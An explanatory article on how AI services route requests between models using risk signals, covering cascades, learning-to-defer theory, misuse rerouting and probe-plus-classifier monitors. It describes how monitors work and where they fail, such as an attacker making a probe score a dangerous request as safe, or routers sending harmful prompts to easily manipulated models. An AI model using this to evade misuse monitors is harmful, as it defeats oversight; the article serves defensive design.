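# Routing requests across multiple AI models using internal risk signals

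## How requests are routed between models and what a risk signal is

Companies that sell access to AI usually run several language models, which are programs that write text in answer to a request. The models differ in price, speed and ability, and a *router* selects which one answers each request. Routers were first used to save money, and since 2025 some services have also used them for safety. Software inside the service computes a *risk signal*, a number that estimates how likely a request or an answer is to lead to harm or error. When the number is high, the service sends the request somewhere other than the model that would have handled it. Whether this makes the service safer depends on how good the estimate is and on what happens to the request after it is redirected.

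Price explains much of the variety. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared twelve commercial models and found that ten million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cost $30 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 20 cents with the much smaller GPT-J. Those models are long out of date, but the models people can use still depend on what they pay. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in October 2026 free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, Plus subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, and Pro subscribers could also choose GPT-6 Astra. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a large model wastes computation on easy questions, while a small one may fail on hard ones.

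### From arrival to answer

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that receives three requests. The first is to reword a meeting note, the second is for a supplier's current return policy, and the third is about whether to carry out an action on a customer's account.

The account request reaches the service as text, along with the earlier conversation and the identity of the account. A gate that uses little compute scores the request before any model starts to write. The operator has set a *threshold*, the score above which the signal triggers an action. This request scores above it, so the router sends it to a larger model instead of the small one. The larger model drafts a reply. A verifier then checks whether the draft has enough evidence and authority behind it, and either releases it or holds it for a member of staff. Each handover from the model or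 classifier that would have handled the request to another model, classifier or person is a *deferral*. The meeting note would have scored low and gone straight to the small model.

The gate has only the request to go on. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built a router that works entirely at this stage. It chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. For a request *q* it estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, and applies this rule:

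send *q* to the strong model if P(strong wins | *q*) ≥ α, and otherwise to the weak model.

The operator sets the threshold α between 0 and 1. Raising it saves money but lowers quality. The router learned its estimates from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and from additional judgments by GPT-4. Even the most expensive version added no more than 0.4% to the cost of generating text with GPT-4.

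In a *cascade*, a cheap model or classifier processes every request first, and the result determines which ones go on to a more expensive model. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used a cascade to tell from news headlines which way the price of gold was heading. GPT-J answered every question first, and a small model they had trained to predict whether an answer is correct scored each answer. The system accepted answers that scored above 0.96 and sent the remaining questions to J1-L, whose answers needed a score above only 0.37. Questions that still had no accepted answer went to GPT-4. An optimiser had chosen both thresholds and the order of the models to maximise accuracy within a fixed budget, so neither threshold measures safety.

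Waiting for a draft before routing takes time, and it costs money if another model has to start again. But the draft can reveal risks that the request doesn't, since an innocent-looking question may lead to a dangerous answer. When misuse is the concern, deciding early prevents the most capable model from writing anything in response to requests routed elsewhere. Moslem and Kelleher note that production systems often use both approaches.

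### Three risks under one name

*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the chance of a wrong answer. Its router may pick several models for one question and combine their answers by vote, or decline to answer. It fails when none of the models it picked gets the question right, or when it declines a question that some model could have answered. To keep the failure rate at or below 5%, for example, the researchers test the router on *n* questions with known answers and choose the threshold that picks the fewest models while keeping (failures + 1)/(*n* + 1) at or below 0.05. With 999 test questions, that allows 49 failures. The guarantee is rigorous, but it holds only while new questions resemble the test questions, and it counts an error in school arithmetic the same as an error in a drug dose.

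Misuse by the sender is a different risk because the danger comes from a good answer. Someone who wants to break into a company's network gains more from a capable model than from a poor one. Harm to the sender is also a separate risk, since a reply can be accurate and lawful and still make things worse for a person in acute distress.

A router that lowers one of these risks can raise another. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) gave harmful prompts to routers designed to save money. Some sent nearly all of the prompts to the weaker model, which in this test was much easier to manipulate into complying. The routers were working as designed, since they chose a model by the type of request and had not been built to detect harm. "Weaker" can mean that a model knows less or that it refuses less, and both may be true of the same small model. Knowing less limits what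 a malicious sender can get from it, while refusing less lets the sender get more.

Abbas and colleagues want a router to weigh how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. They define the expected cost of a request as the cost of computing, retries and human review, plus, for each type of failure *k*, its probability times its damage, *p*ₖ × *L*ₖ. They leave out harms without a defensible price, such as a severe clinical error, and have the operator cap the probability of those harms instead. They report no experiments testing the framework, and they concede that the caps remain a value judgment.

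### Where a risky request goes

A flagged request can be refused or sent to one of four destinations. One is a more careful model, which suits requests where the sender may be harmed. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of this kind (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch mid-chat to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The switch was temporary, and the system chose a model separately for each message.

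Developers can route suspected misuse to a less capable model, on the reasoning that it can give less harmful help. OpenAI has rerouted suspected hacking requests to a weaker model, and some requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 go to an Opus model instead. The Opus model is the *fallback model*, which answers when a risk signal stops the requested model from answering. The sender still gets a reply, so a false alarm does less damage than it would if the request were refused.

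A further check postpones the decision so that a classifier that uses more compute may reassess the request, or the service may ask for more information. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests may be refused or "require additional checks", and that this sometimes happens to legitimate requests.

A person is the most expensive destination for a request, and the natural one when an action is irreversible. Abbas and colleagues point out that reviewers have limited attention and tend to lean on automated suggestions. A system that sends most requests to people may also be safe but too expensive to be worth using. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning theory that studies how to train a rule for when to hand a case to someone or something else. It compares the expected loss of keeping the case with the expected loss of handing it over,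 including the cost of the handover.

### What the signals read

A model's own confidence is often the signal that takes the least computation to obtain. It may be the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, or the verdict it gives when the service prompts it to check its draft. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these verdicts. Moslem and Kelleher cite work that found them unreliable as estimates of confidence, but they also cite AutoMix, a cascade in which a small model's check of its own draft was useful for deciding when to call a larger model. Confidence can help identify wrong answers, but it is nearly useless for identifying misuse, because a model can be both confident and correct about how to do something harmful.

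An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numerical states while it processes text. The model already computes these states, so the probe adds little computation. Developers can train a probe to predict anything for which they have labelled examples. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes to detect misuse. Moslem and Kelleher's survey describes RouteLMT, a translation router that uses a small model's states to estimate how much a large model would improve on the small model's translation. Probes can be fragile. The survey also covers work in which probes that did well on text performed much worse when requests contained images.

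A separate classifier is another model that reads the request, the draft or both. An operator can retrain it without changing the model that answers, and can use it with a model whose internals the operator can't access. It requires an extra pass over every text. A small classifier keeps this overhead low but may miss what a larger one would detect. FrugalGPT's scoring model, for example, was far smaller than any of the models whose answers it scored.

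The last signal is the account's recent history. When someone splits a forbidden task into twenty innocent-looking questions, the task is visible only across the sequence, so a service can count an account's earlier flags and lower the threshold for rerouting its next request. Because this signal depends on the user as well as the text, a security researcher with a few past false alarms may have later, unrelated requests sent to another model too.

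### From saving money to acting on risk

The early routers were designed around cost and quality alone. FrugalGPT is best known for cutting costs by 98% while matching the accuracy of the best single model, but in the gold-price experiment it cut costs by 80% with accuracy 1.5 points higher. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that these are different operating points of one system. Ong and colleagues reported savings that varied with the test. On open-ended conversation questions, the best router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 at 95% of GPT-4's quality. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, the factor was 1.41 at 92% of GPT-4's quality.

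Researchers have since developed successors to both systems. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) and *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) list some that can choose among many models because they learn a compact description of each model's strengths, or map tasks, requests and models as a graph. Others choose a model first and then check its draft. Moslem's CRE-Router groups requests by meaning and sends each group to the most cost-effective model for it. A classifier then checks the cheaper models' drafts and escalates the poor ones.

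Commercial routers have begun to score requests on more than difficulty. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the internet company Cloudflare released a router whose classifier rates a request's complexity, ambiguity, context dependence and "stakes". In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as sending everything to Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten points lower.

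OpenAI cut back ChatGPT's routing by difficulty but, as of mid-October 2026, had kept its routing for safety. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router as choosing by conversation type, complexity, need for tools and explicit requests to think hard. Users protested, and many blamed the router, Fortune (2025) reported. The test of safety routing followed in September. In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-priced Go plans to reasoning models, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By mid-October 2026 the fastest setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer moved up for complex requests either, but OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT could "still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI had removed that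 passage from the page by 31 October, so its later position is unclear.

### How good a signal has to be

At any threshold, a signal makes two kinds of errors. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests it flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful requests it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest.

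| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 flags, 95 are right, which is under 1%. The share is this low because harmful requests are so rare, not because the detector is bad. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and these outnumber the harmful requests a hundred to one. For half the flags to be right at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

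The effect of those 9,999 false alarms depends on where flagged requests go. If every flag goes to a person, staff read about 106 requests for each harmful one they find. If flags go to a slower, more careful model, 9,999 people wait a little longer, and if they go to a less capable model, 9,999 people may get a worse answer. A second classifier could reduce the false alarms by checking the flagged requests. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, but that is unlikely when both classifiers read the same text.

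Developers often report a signal's *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the detector in the example outputs only flag or no flag, and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.97. This is close to perfect even though 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, because AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful cases are.

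*Calibration* does depend on how common harmful requests are. If a signal is calibrated, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% risk turn out to be harmful. Suppose the developers had tuned the same detector on a test set in which half the requests were harmful. A flag would be right 99% of the time on that set, so they might assign every flagged request a 99% risk. In live traffic, under 1% of flagged requests are harmful. The detector would still rank requests exactly as well as before, but its risk estimate would be too high by a factor of about a hundred.

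*Distribution shift*, a difference between the requests a system was tuned on and those it receives in use, can also make the ranking less accurate. One router that Ong and colleagues trained only on Chatbot Arena votes did worse than random routing on MMLU. It had to send 55.8% of the questions to GPT-4 to recover half the quality gap between the weak model and GPT-4, while random routing needed about 50%. After they added about 1,500 exam questions with known answers to the training data, the router had to send only 35.4%. Such a sample is harder to collect for a service that monitors for misuse, because harmful requests are rare and the people who send them have reason to disguise them.

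## When handing a request over lowers risk: the theory of learning to defer

Even a perfectly calibrated risk signal is not enough to decide whether to pass a request on. If a model has a 30% chance of getting an answer wrong, passing the request on helps only if the recipient is less likely to be wrong, which the signal doesn't measure. More than fifty years ago, statisticians solved the simplest version of this decision, where the choice is between answering and giving no answer. Later work replaced giving no answer with passing the request to a second decision-maker, who can also make mistakes.

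### Declining to answer at a fixed price

C. K. Chow, who had studied character-recognition systems in the 1950s, described the best rule for declining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it in modern terms. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs a fixed amount *c*, which is less than one half. If the most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Chow's rule compares the two costs:

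decline if 1 − *p* ≥ *c*, and otherwise give the most likely answer.

With *c* = 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. The estimate can be quite inaccurate without doing any harm, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold for each request.

Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers the error rate on answered requests and increases the share declined. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on that share. If the system declines whenever its confidence is below *t*, every declined request had more than a 1 − *t* chance of error. The share declined therefore can't exceed the error rate the system would have had without declining, divided by 1 − *t*. A model that would err on 2% of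 requests if it answered them all, and that declines below 80% confidence, should decline at most 10% of them. If it declines 25%, an operator can conclude that its confidence scores are too low.

These results assume that the probabilities are exact. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A router could similarly use one threshold for medical questions and another for programming questions if its signal underestimates the risk of error for one and overestimates it for the other.

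### When the recipient can be wrong too

A fixed penalty for declining a request poorly describes a service with several models, because another model or a person still has to answer it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. The program learns that it is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it passes those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient would be better off with the program's uncertain answer. The program should also pass on more of the kinds of cases the doctor knows well, including some the program is fairly sure about.

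Madras and colleagues therefore trained the program to minimise a total loss in which each declined case adds the recipient's loss on that case, rather than the fixed constant Chow used. They called this *learning to defer* and proved that Chow's setting is the special case in which the recipient's loss never varies. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because real decision data is hard to obtain. Deferral improved accuracy, fairness or both, even when the simulated decision-maker was biased or inconsistent.

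Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss in the form that most later papers use. For a request *x* with correct answer *y*, the system consists of a model *h* and a rule *r*, where *r*(*x*) = 1 means "defer" and *r*(*x*) = 0 means "keep". The expert may be a person or another model. The loss is the average, over all requests, of

(cost of *h*'s answer, if *r*(*x*) = 0) + (cost of the expert's answer, if *r*(*x*) = 1).

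Exactly one of the two terms applies to each request. Nothing in the loss links the decision on one request to the decision on another, so the lowest total comes from making the cheaper choice every time. When the cost is simply 1 for an error, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about *x*. With several models to choose from, the rule becomes:

send *x* to the model with the lowest expected cost on *x*.

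Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest a cost of α for an error plus a fee β for using the expert, where each expert can have its own α and β. The expected cost is then α times the chance of an error, plus β. An expensive model has to be sufficiently more accurate on the request at hand, not just on average, to offset its higher fee.

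The expert may have information the router lacks; a member of staff, for instance, can look up an account's records. The rule allows for this by using the expert's chance of being right given the router's information. This makes it the best rule available to that router, though a router with more information might do better.

### Two requests that a threshold gets wrong

Suppose a service receives two requests, a question about local building regulations and a drug dose conversion. The first model has a 0.30 chance of error on the building question and a 0.08 chance on the dose. The second model is better at arithmetic but worse on local facts, so its chance of error is 0.35 on the building question and 0.01 on the dose. Deferral carries no penalty for now.

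An operator who looks only at the first model's risk might set a threshold of 0.20. The risk on the building question is above that threshold, so the question goes to the second model, which is worse at answering it. The dose question stays with the first model, although the second would almost certainly get it right.

| Rule | Building question | Dose question | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
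| Never defer | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Defer when the first model's risk is above 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Always defer | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Best rule | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The threshold rule is worse than having no router. A threshold above 0.30 defers neither request, one below 0.08 defers both, and one in between defers only the building question. No threshold on the first model's risk can defer the dose question alone, so none achieves 0.31.

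The risk signal in this example is perfectly calibrated and correctly ranks the building question as riskier. However, it estimates how likely the first model is to be wrong, while the decision depends on how much the second model would reduce that chance. The reduction is −0.05 for the building question and 0.07 for the dose question.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for deferral to this rule. If calling the second model carries a penalty *c*, measured in errors, the best rule defers only when doing so reduces the chance of error by more than *c*. The dose question is worth deferring at any penalty below 0.07. The paper also shows that each wrong decision adds exactly the gap between the two options. Deferring the building question adds 0.05 and keeping the dose question adds 0.07, which together account for the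 0.12 difference between the threshold rule and the best one. A router can therefore get many close calls wrong with little added error, as long as it is right where the models differ greatly.

### When confidence is enough

Many working cascades use a threshold on the first model's confidence, and this often works. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a threshold matches the best rule whenever ranking requests by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. In the example above, the two orders are opposite because the first model is more reliable on the dose question but has its only advantage on the building question. If the second model instead had the same 0.05 chance of error on every request, the orders would match and a threshold would work.

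The first model's confidence is sometimes enough to decide when to hand a request over. The simplest such case is when the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every request. A strong general-purpose model behind a weak one may come close to this, but a specialist does not. To test this, the researchers built an image classifier that recognised all the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and placed a larger model behind it. When they trained the larger model on every category, a rule that used both models' confidence did little better than one that used only the first model's. They then trained the larger model on all the dog pictures and only 4% or 2% of the others. The rule that used only the first model's confidence sent the larger model non-dog pictures, which it was bad at recognising, and the rule that used both models' confidence did much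 better.

Another failure came from questions that neither model could answer. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, another image collection. The first model had low confidence on these categories, so the confidence rule deferred them to the second model, which could also only guess. The cascade used up its budget on cases where deferring could not help. A service can waste its budget in the same way on requests that have no knowable answer, such as a question about tomorrow's share price.

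Running the second model on every request to measure its confidence would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict, from the first model's outputs alone, when the second model would do better. The network outperformed the confidence rule in the specialist and random-label tests. However, when they trained the specialist on 8% of the non-dog images, the specialist's advantage became harder to predict. The network then overfitted its training examples and failed to generalise, although it had only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

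More examples would help, but slowly. In the paper's guarantee for this kind of rule, the part of the error bound due to limited data shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many. This is a worst-case bound, and real routers may learn faster, but it is still discouraging for a service with few confirmed cases of harm to learn from. All of the experiments used image classifiers, and the paper leaves language models to future work.

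### Training on a loss that moves in steps

The best rule requires probabilities that nobody knows, so a developer has to train the router on examples. The aim is to find parameters that make the deferral loss on those examples as low as possible. Modern training makes many small adjustments to the parameters, using the slope of the loss to choose the direction of each one. The deferral loss has no useful slope, because a small adjustment usually changes no routing decisions and leaves the loss flat, and when a decision does change, the loss jumps. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) describes minimising the deferral loss directly as intractable for most of the model families in use.

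Developers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the real one. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives a score to every ordinary answer and to "defer", and the scores are positive and sum to 1. For each training example the surrogate is

−log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "defer"), with the last term counted only if the expert was right.

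Training rewards a high score for the correct answer and, on the kinds of request the expert gets right, a high score for "defer". If *e* is the expert's chance of being right, then at the minimum of the training loss each answer's score is its probability of being correct divided by 1 + *e*, and the score for "defer" is *e* divided by 1 + *e*. For the building question, the first model's best answer scores 0.70/1.65, or 0.42, and "defer" scores 0.65/1.65, or 0.39, so the system keeps the answer. For the dose question, the best answer scores 0.46 and "defer" scores 0.50, so the system defers. In both cases, picking the highest score gives the same decision as the best rule.

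A surrogate with this property is *Bayes-consistent*, meaning that minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag's was the first for learning to defer. The guarantee has a large gap because it assumes that training can choose from every possible function, when in practice it chooses from a limited family, such as networks of a given size. Theorists call this family *H*.

Mao and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee in 2023 for a whole class of surrogates that handle several experts. Their *H-consistency bound* applies to the family in use and limits how far the deferral loss can be from its best value at any stage of training. For a surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag's type with *n* experts, and a family that includes the best possible solution, the bound is

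excess deferral loss ≤ √2 × (*n* + 1) × √(excess surrogate loss).

With two experts, bringing the surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees that the deferral loss is within about 0.04 of the best achievable. If the surrogate loss is only within 0.01 of its minimum, the deferral loss is guaranteed only to be within 0.42, which is almost uninformative for a loss that runs from 0 to 1. The bound also loosens as the number of experts grows.

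The 2025 paper addresses a different weakness in the earlier surrogates for several experts. Even with unlimited data, minimising them could lead to a router that incurs some loss when the family contains one that never does. A surrogate is *realizable H-consistent* if minimising it always leads to a loss-free router when the family contains one. Mao and colleagues constructed such surrogates, including some for the case where the models already exist and the developer trains only the router, as is usual for services that route between language models. For this case, they proved all three guarantees for two experts, and for more than two under additional assumptions.

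Such a service loses one advantage of joint training. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model facing two groups of cases, one of which the expert handles perfectly. When trained alone on both groups, the model fits neither, but when trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the first group to the expert and learn the other one well.

Consistency rules out one kind of failure, where training succeeds but produces the wrong rule. It can't make up for too few examples or costs the operator has set badly. Consistent surrogates can also fit their training data poorly in practice, and the 2023 paper cites later work that corrected Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate for this reason.

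### Adding the severity of a failure

An error in the drug dose could do far more damage than an error about building regulations. The theory can account for this by multiplying each chance of error by the damage the error would do. If deferring carries no penalty, this doesn't change which model should answer, because it scales both models' expected damage on the same request equally. Severity matters once there is a penalty. Suppose the penalty for calling the second model equals 0.10 of a minor error. The reduction of 0.07 on the dose question is then too small to justify the call. But if a dosing error counts as fifty minor errors, the reduction is worth 3.5 minor errors, far more than the penalty. On the building question, greater severity would only strengthen the case for keeping the request, since the second model is worse at it.

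Abbas and colleagues, whose framework weighs severity in this way, warn that a router can predict average answer quality well and still send the wrong high-severity cases to the cheap model. Their framework picks the system with the highest net value among those that stay within its caps on severe harms. It uses net value because value per dollar can favour a cheap system that does very little. In their illustrative example, each correct completion is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at a cost of $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The first has the higher ratio of value to cost (20 versus 9), but the second has the higher net value per request ($0.80 versus $0.19).

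Capping the probability of a severe harm is similar to setting a penalty for it, except that the operator doesn't have to specify the penalty. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that limiting the share of requests a cascade may defer is equivalent, under mild conditions, to applying a suitable penalty to each deferral. The same reasoning applies to a cap on the probability of harm. Among routers that stay within the cap, the one that serves users best behaves as if each unit of that probability carried a penalty, and a tighter cap implies a larger penalty.

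*Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design that includes severity. Its router serves agents that operate a computer from screenshots by choosing where to click. A small model proposes each action, and the router keeps the proposal if the model's confidence meets a threshold, which rises from 0.80 for easy actions to 0.92 for hard ones. A separate check compares the action with examples of dangerous ones, such as clicking "Delete All" instead of "Save". If the resulting risk score is above a set limit, the router sends the action to the largest model whatever the cost, and the check runs again before anything happens on screen.

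This override is a threshold on risk alone, so it works only if the largest model is better at the risky actions. The paper's evidence gives some reason to doubt that. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on the screens of professional software, GPT-4o found 0.8% of them, while OS-Atlas, a specialist model a small fraction of GPT-4o's estimated size, found 18.9%. In a pool containing those two, the override would send the most dangerous clicks to GPT-4o, which is worse at finding the button. The paper's analysis, however, uses two sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and the larger version is better on average, with 43.6% against 29.0%.

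The measured savings come from a test of five text-based tasks with 20 model calls in total. Routing cut the cost by 69%, and by 86% when the agent had notes from earlier work. The figures for controlling a screen are projections, with savings of 52% to 78% and accuracy within about two percentage points of using the large model for everything. The projected accuracy figures do not follow from the paper's formula, which averages the two models' accuracy according to how often each one acts. With 35% of actions going to the large model, that average is 0.65 × 29.0 + 0.35 × 43.6, or about 34%, but the paper reports 42.1%. A router that escalated just the right actions could beat the average, but the authors did not measure how well theirs chooses or whether the safety override prevents any harm.

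### Applying the rule to misuse

The formula in this part comes from none of these papers. It extends their rule to senders who want to do harm, for whom a correct answer is the dangerous one. For a request *x* and a model *j*, the expected harm from misuse is

*q* × *a*ⱼ × *u*ⱼ,

where *q* is the chance that the sender is malicious, *a*ⱼ is the chance that the model complies, and *u*ⱼ is the harm its help adds beyond what the sender could have done anyway. Honest senders may get a poorer answer from some models, and this loss, *s*ⱼ, counts as a cost too. The total expected cost of using model *j* is

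*q* × *a*ⱼ × *u*ⱼ + (1 − *q*) × *s*ⱼ,

and the rule is again to pick the model with the lowest total. Rerouting from a capable model to a weaker fallback model lowers the expected cost when the misuse it prevents outweighs the poorer service to honest senders.

Suppose a poorer answer harms an honest sender by 1 unit. Suppose also that the capable model complies with 10% of malicious requests of a certain kind, and its help adds 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm from a malicious sender is 100 units. The fallback model is easier to persuade and complies with 60%, but its help adds only 50 units, so the expected harm is 30. Rerouting therefore prevents 70 units of expected harm if the sender is malicious and causes 1 unit if the sender is honest. The two balance when *q*, the probability that the sender is malicious, is 1 in 71, or about 1.4%.

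The detector in the earlier example falls short of this, since only 95 of the 10,094 requests it flagged were harmful. Among its flags, *q* is about 0.9%, so rerouting a flagged request prevents 0.66 units of harm on average but causes honest senders a loss of 0.99. If a second classifier narrowed the flags to 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests, *q* would rise to 47%. Rerouting would then prevent about 33 units of harm per request, with a loss to honest senders of roughly half a unit. Whether a flag justifies rerouting therefore depends on both the detector and how much damage the operator thinks is at stake.

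Suppose the fallback model's help adds 200 units of harm instead of 50. Its expected harm is then 0.60 × 200 = 120, more than the capable model's 100. Rerouting makes things worse for every value of *q*, and a more accurate detector would increase the harm by finding more malicious senders to reroute. This is the danger in the cost-saving routers that sent harmful prompts to a more easily manipulated model. A risk score estimates only *q*, so to know whether the fallback model is safer, the operator has to test how often each model complies and how useful its help is when it does.

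### What the rule takes for granted

Mozannar and Sontag's theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently from the same stable stream of requests that the system will later receive. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a case where this is false. They trained two models on image collections with 500 pictures of each common category and only 50 of each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare categories. The confidence rule could not account for this and did worse than the learned rule, which deferred the rare categories. Newer work such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies routers that keep learning as the experts change.

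The misuse formula also treats *q* and *a*ⱼ as fixed, although a sender who notices the rerouting can reword the request and change both.

The developer also has to know the losses that errors cause. Learning where one model beats another requires running both on at least a sample of the same requests and judging the answers. That is feasible for exam questions, but with misuse, the service seldom finds out what the sender did with the answer. Abbas and colleagues add that when nobody specifies whose losses count, the default is the operator's point of view, so harm to people who have no claim against the company can be left out. They propose applying the caps on severe harm to each affected group separately, because an average can hide a much higher failure rate in one group.

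Finally, the rule treats each request in isolation, which makes sense only if the recipient can handle everything it is sent. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and the rule picks 500, their time is best spent on the 100 where they would reduce the expected cost most, which may not be the 100 with the highest risk scores. A higher fee for deferral achieves this when the shortage is steady, but a sudden surge is harder to manage. Abbas and colleagues note that a system close to its limits may respond by cutting the text the model can see or by switching off a verifier. The recipient's chance of error then depends on how many other requests the router has sent it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem of congested experts in systems that use language models.

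## Activation probes that call in a second classifier: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built misuse detectors that work as cascades. An activation probe scores every request, and a language model acting as a second classifier checks some of them. The cascade defers only the decision about whether a request is harmful. The same model answers whatever the outcome, whereas with Claude Fable 5 a classifier can switch the answering model. As with any deferral, using the second classifier is worthwhile only where it reduces the chance of error by enough to justify its cost.

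### How a linear probe scores text

A language model processes text as tokens, and for each token every layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability. Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token, the weights were 1.5, 0.4 and 2.0, and the constant was −2. A token with activations 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 would score 1.2 − 0.2 + 2.4 − 2 = 1.4, a probability of 80%. A token with activations 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 would score −1.21, a probability of 23%.

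To find the probe's weights, developers run labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the language model and record the activations. They then adjust the probe's weights until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low, without changing the language model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how little computation a probe adds. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

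A probe scores each token, but a request needs a single score. Averaging the token scores is the simplest solution, but it fails on long inputs. Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a probability of 0.05, and a 10,000-token request contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that score 0.9 each. The average is 0.052, almost the same as for a harmless request.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a running average instead. At each token, the new value is half the token's own probability plus half the previous value, and the request's score is the highest value reached. In the example, the running average climbs from 0.05 to 0.87 within five tokens of the harmful passage, whereas a single token at 0.9 would raise it only to 0.48. In the paper's tests, a probe that averaged over the whole input did worse than the smallest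 separate classifier. A probe that used the running average did about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

### Clearing, flagging and passing on

A cascade with two thresholds sorts requests into three groups by the probe's score *p*:

- if *p* is at or below the low threshold, clear the request;
- if *p* is at or above the high threshold, flag it;
- if *p* is in between, pass it to the second classifier, whose verdict is final.

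With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, for instance, the service would answer a request that scores 0.05 and flag one that scores 0.98. One that scores 0.5 would go to the second classifier. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the second classifier and costs more. If *f* is the share passed on, the average cost per request is

cost of the probe + *f* × cost of the second classifier.

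Some designs omit the high threshold, so the probe never flags a request by itself and sends everything above the low threshold to the second classifier. A false alarm from the probe then uses some computing but doesn't affect the user. The developer can therefore set the low threshold so that the probe sends on more requests, which matters because the second classifier never checks a request that the probe has cleared. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can make the probe score a dangerous request as safe has defeated the whole cascade, however good the second classifier is.

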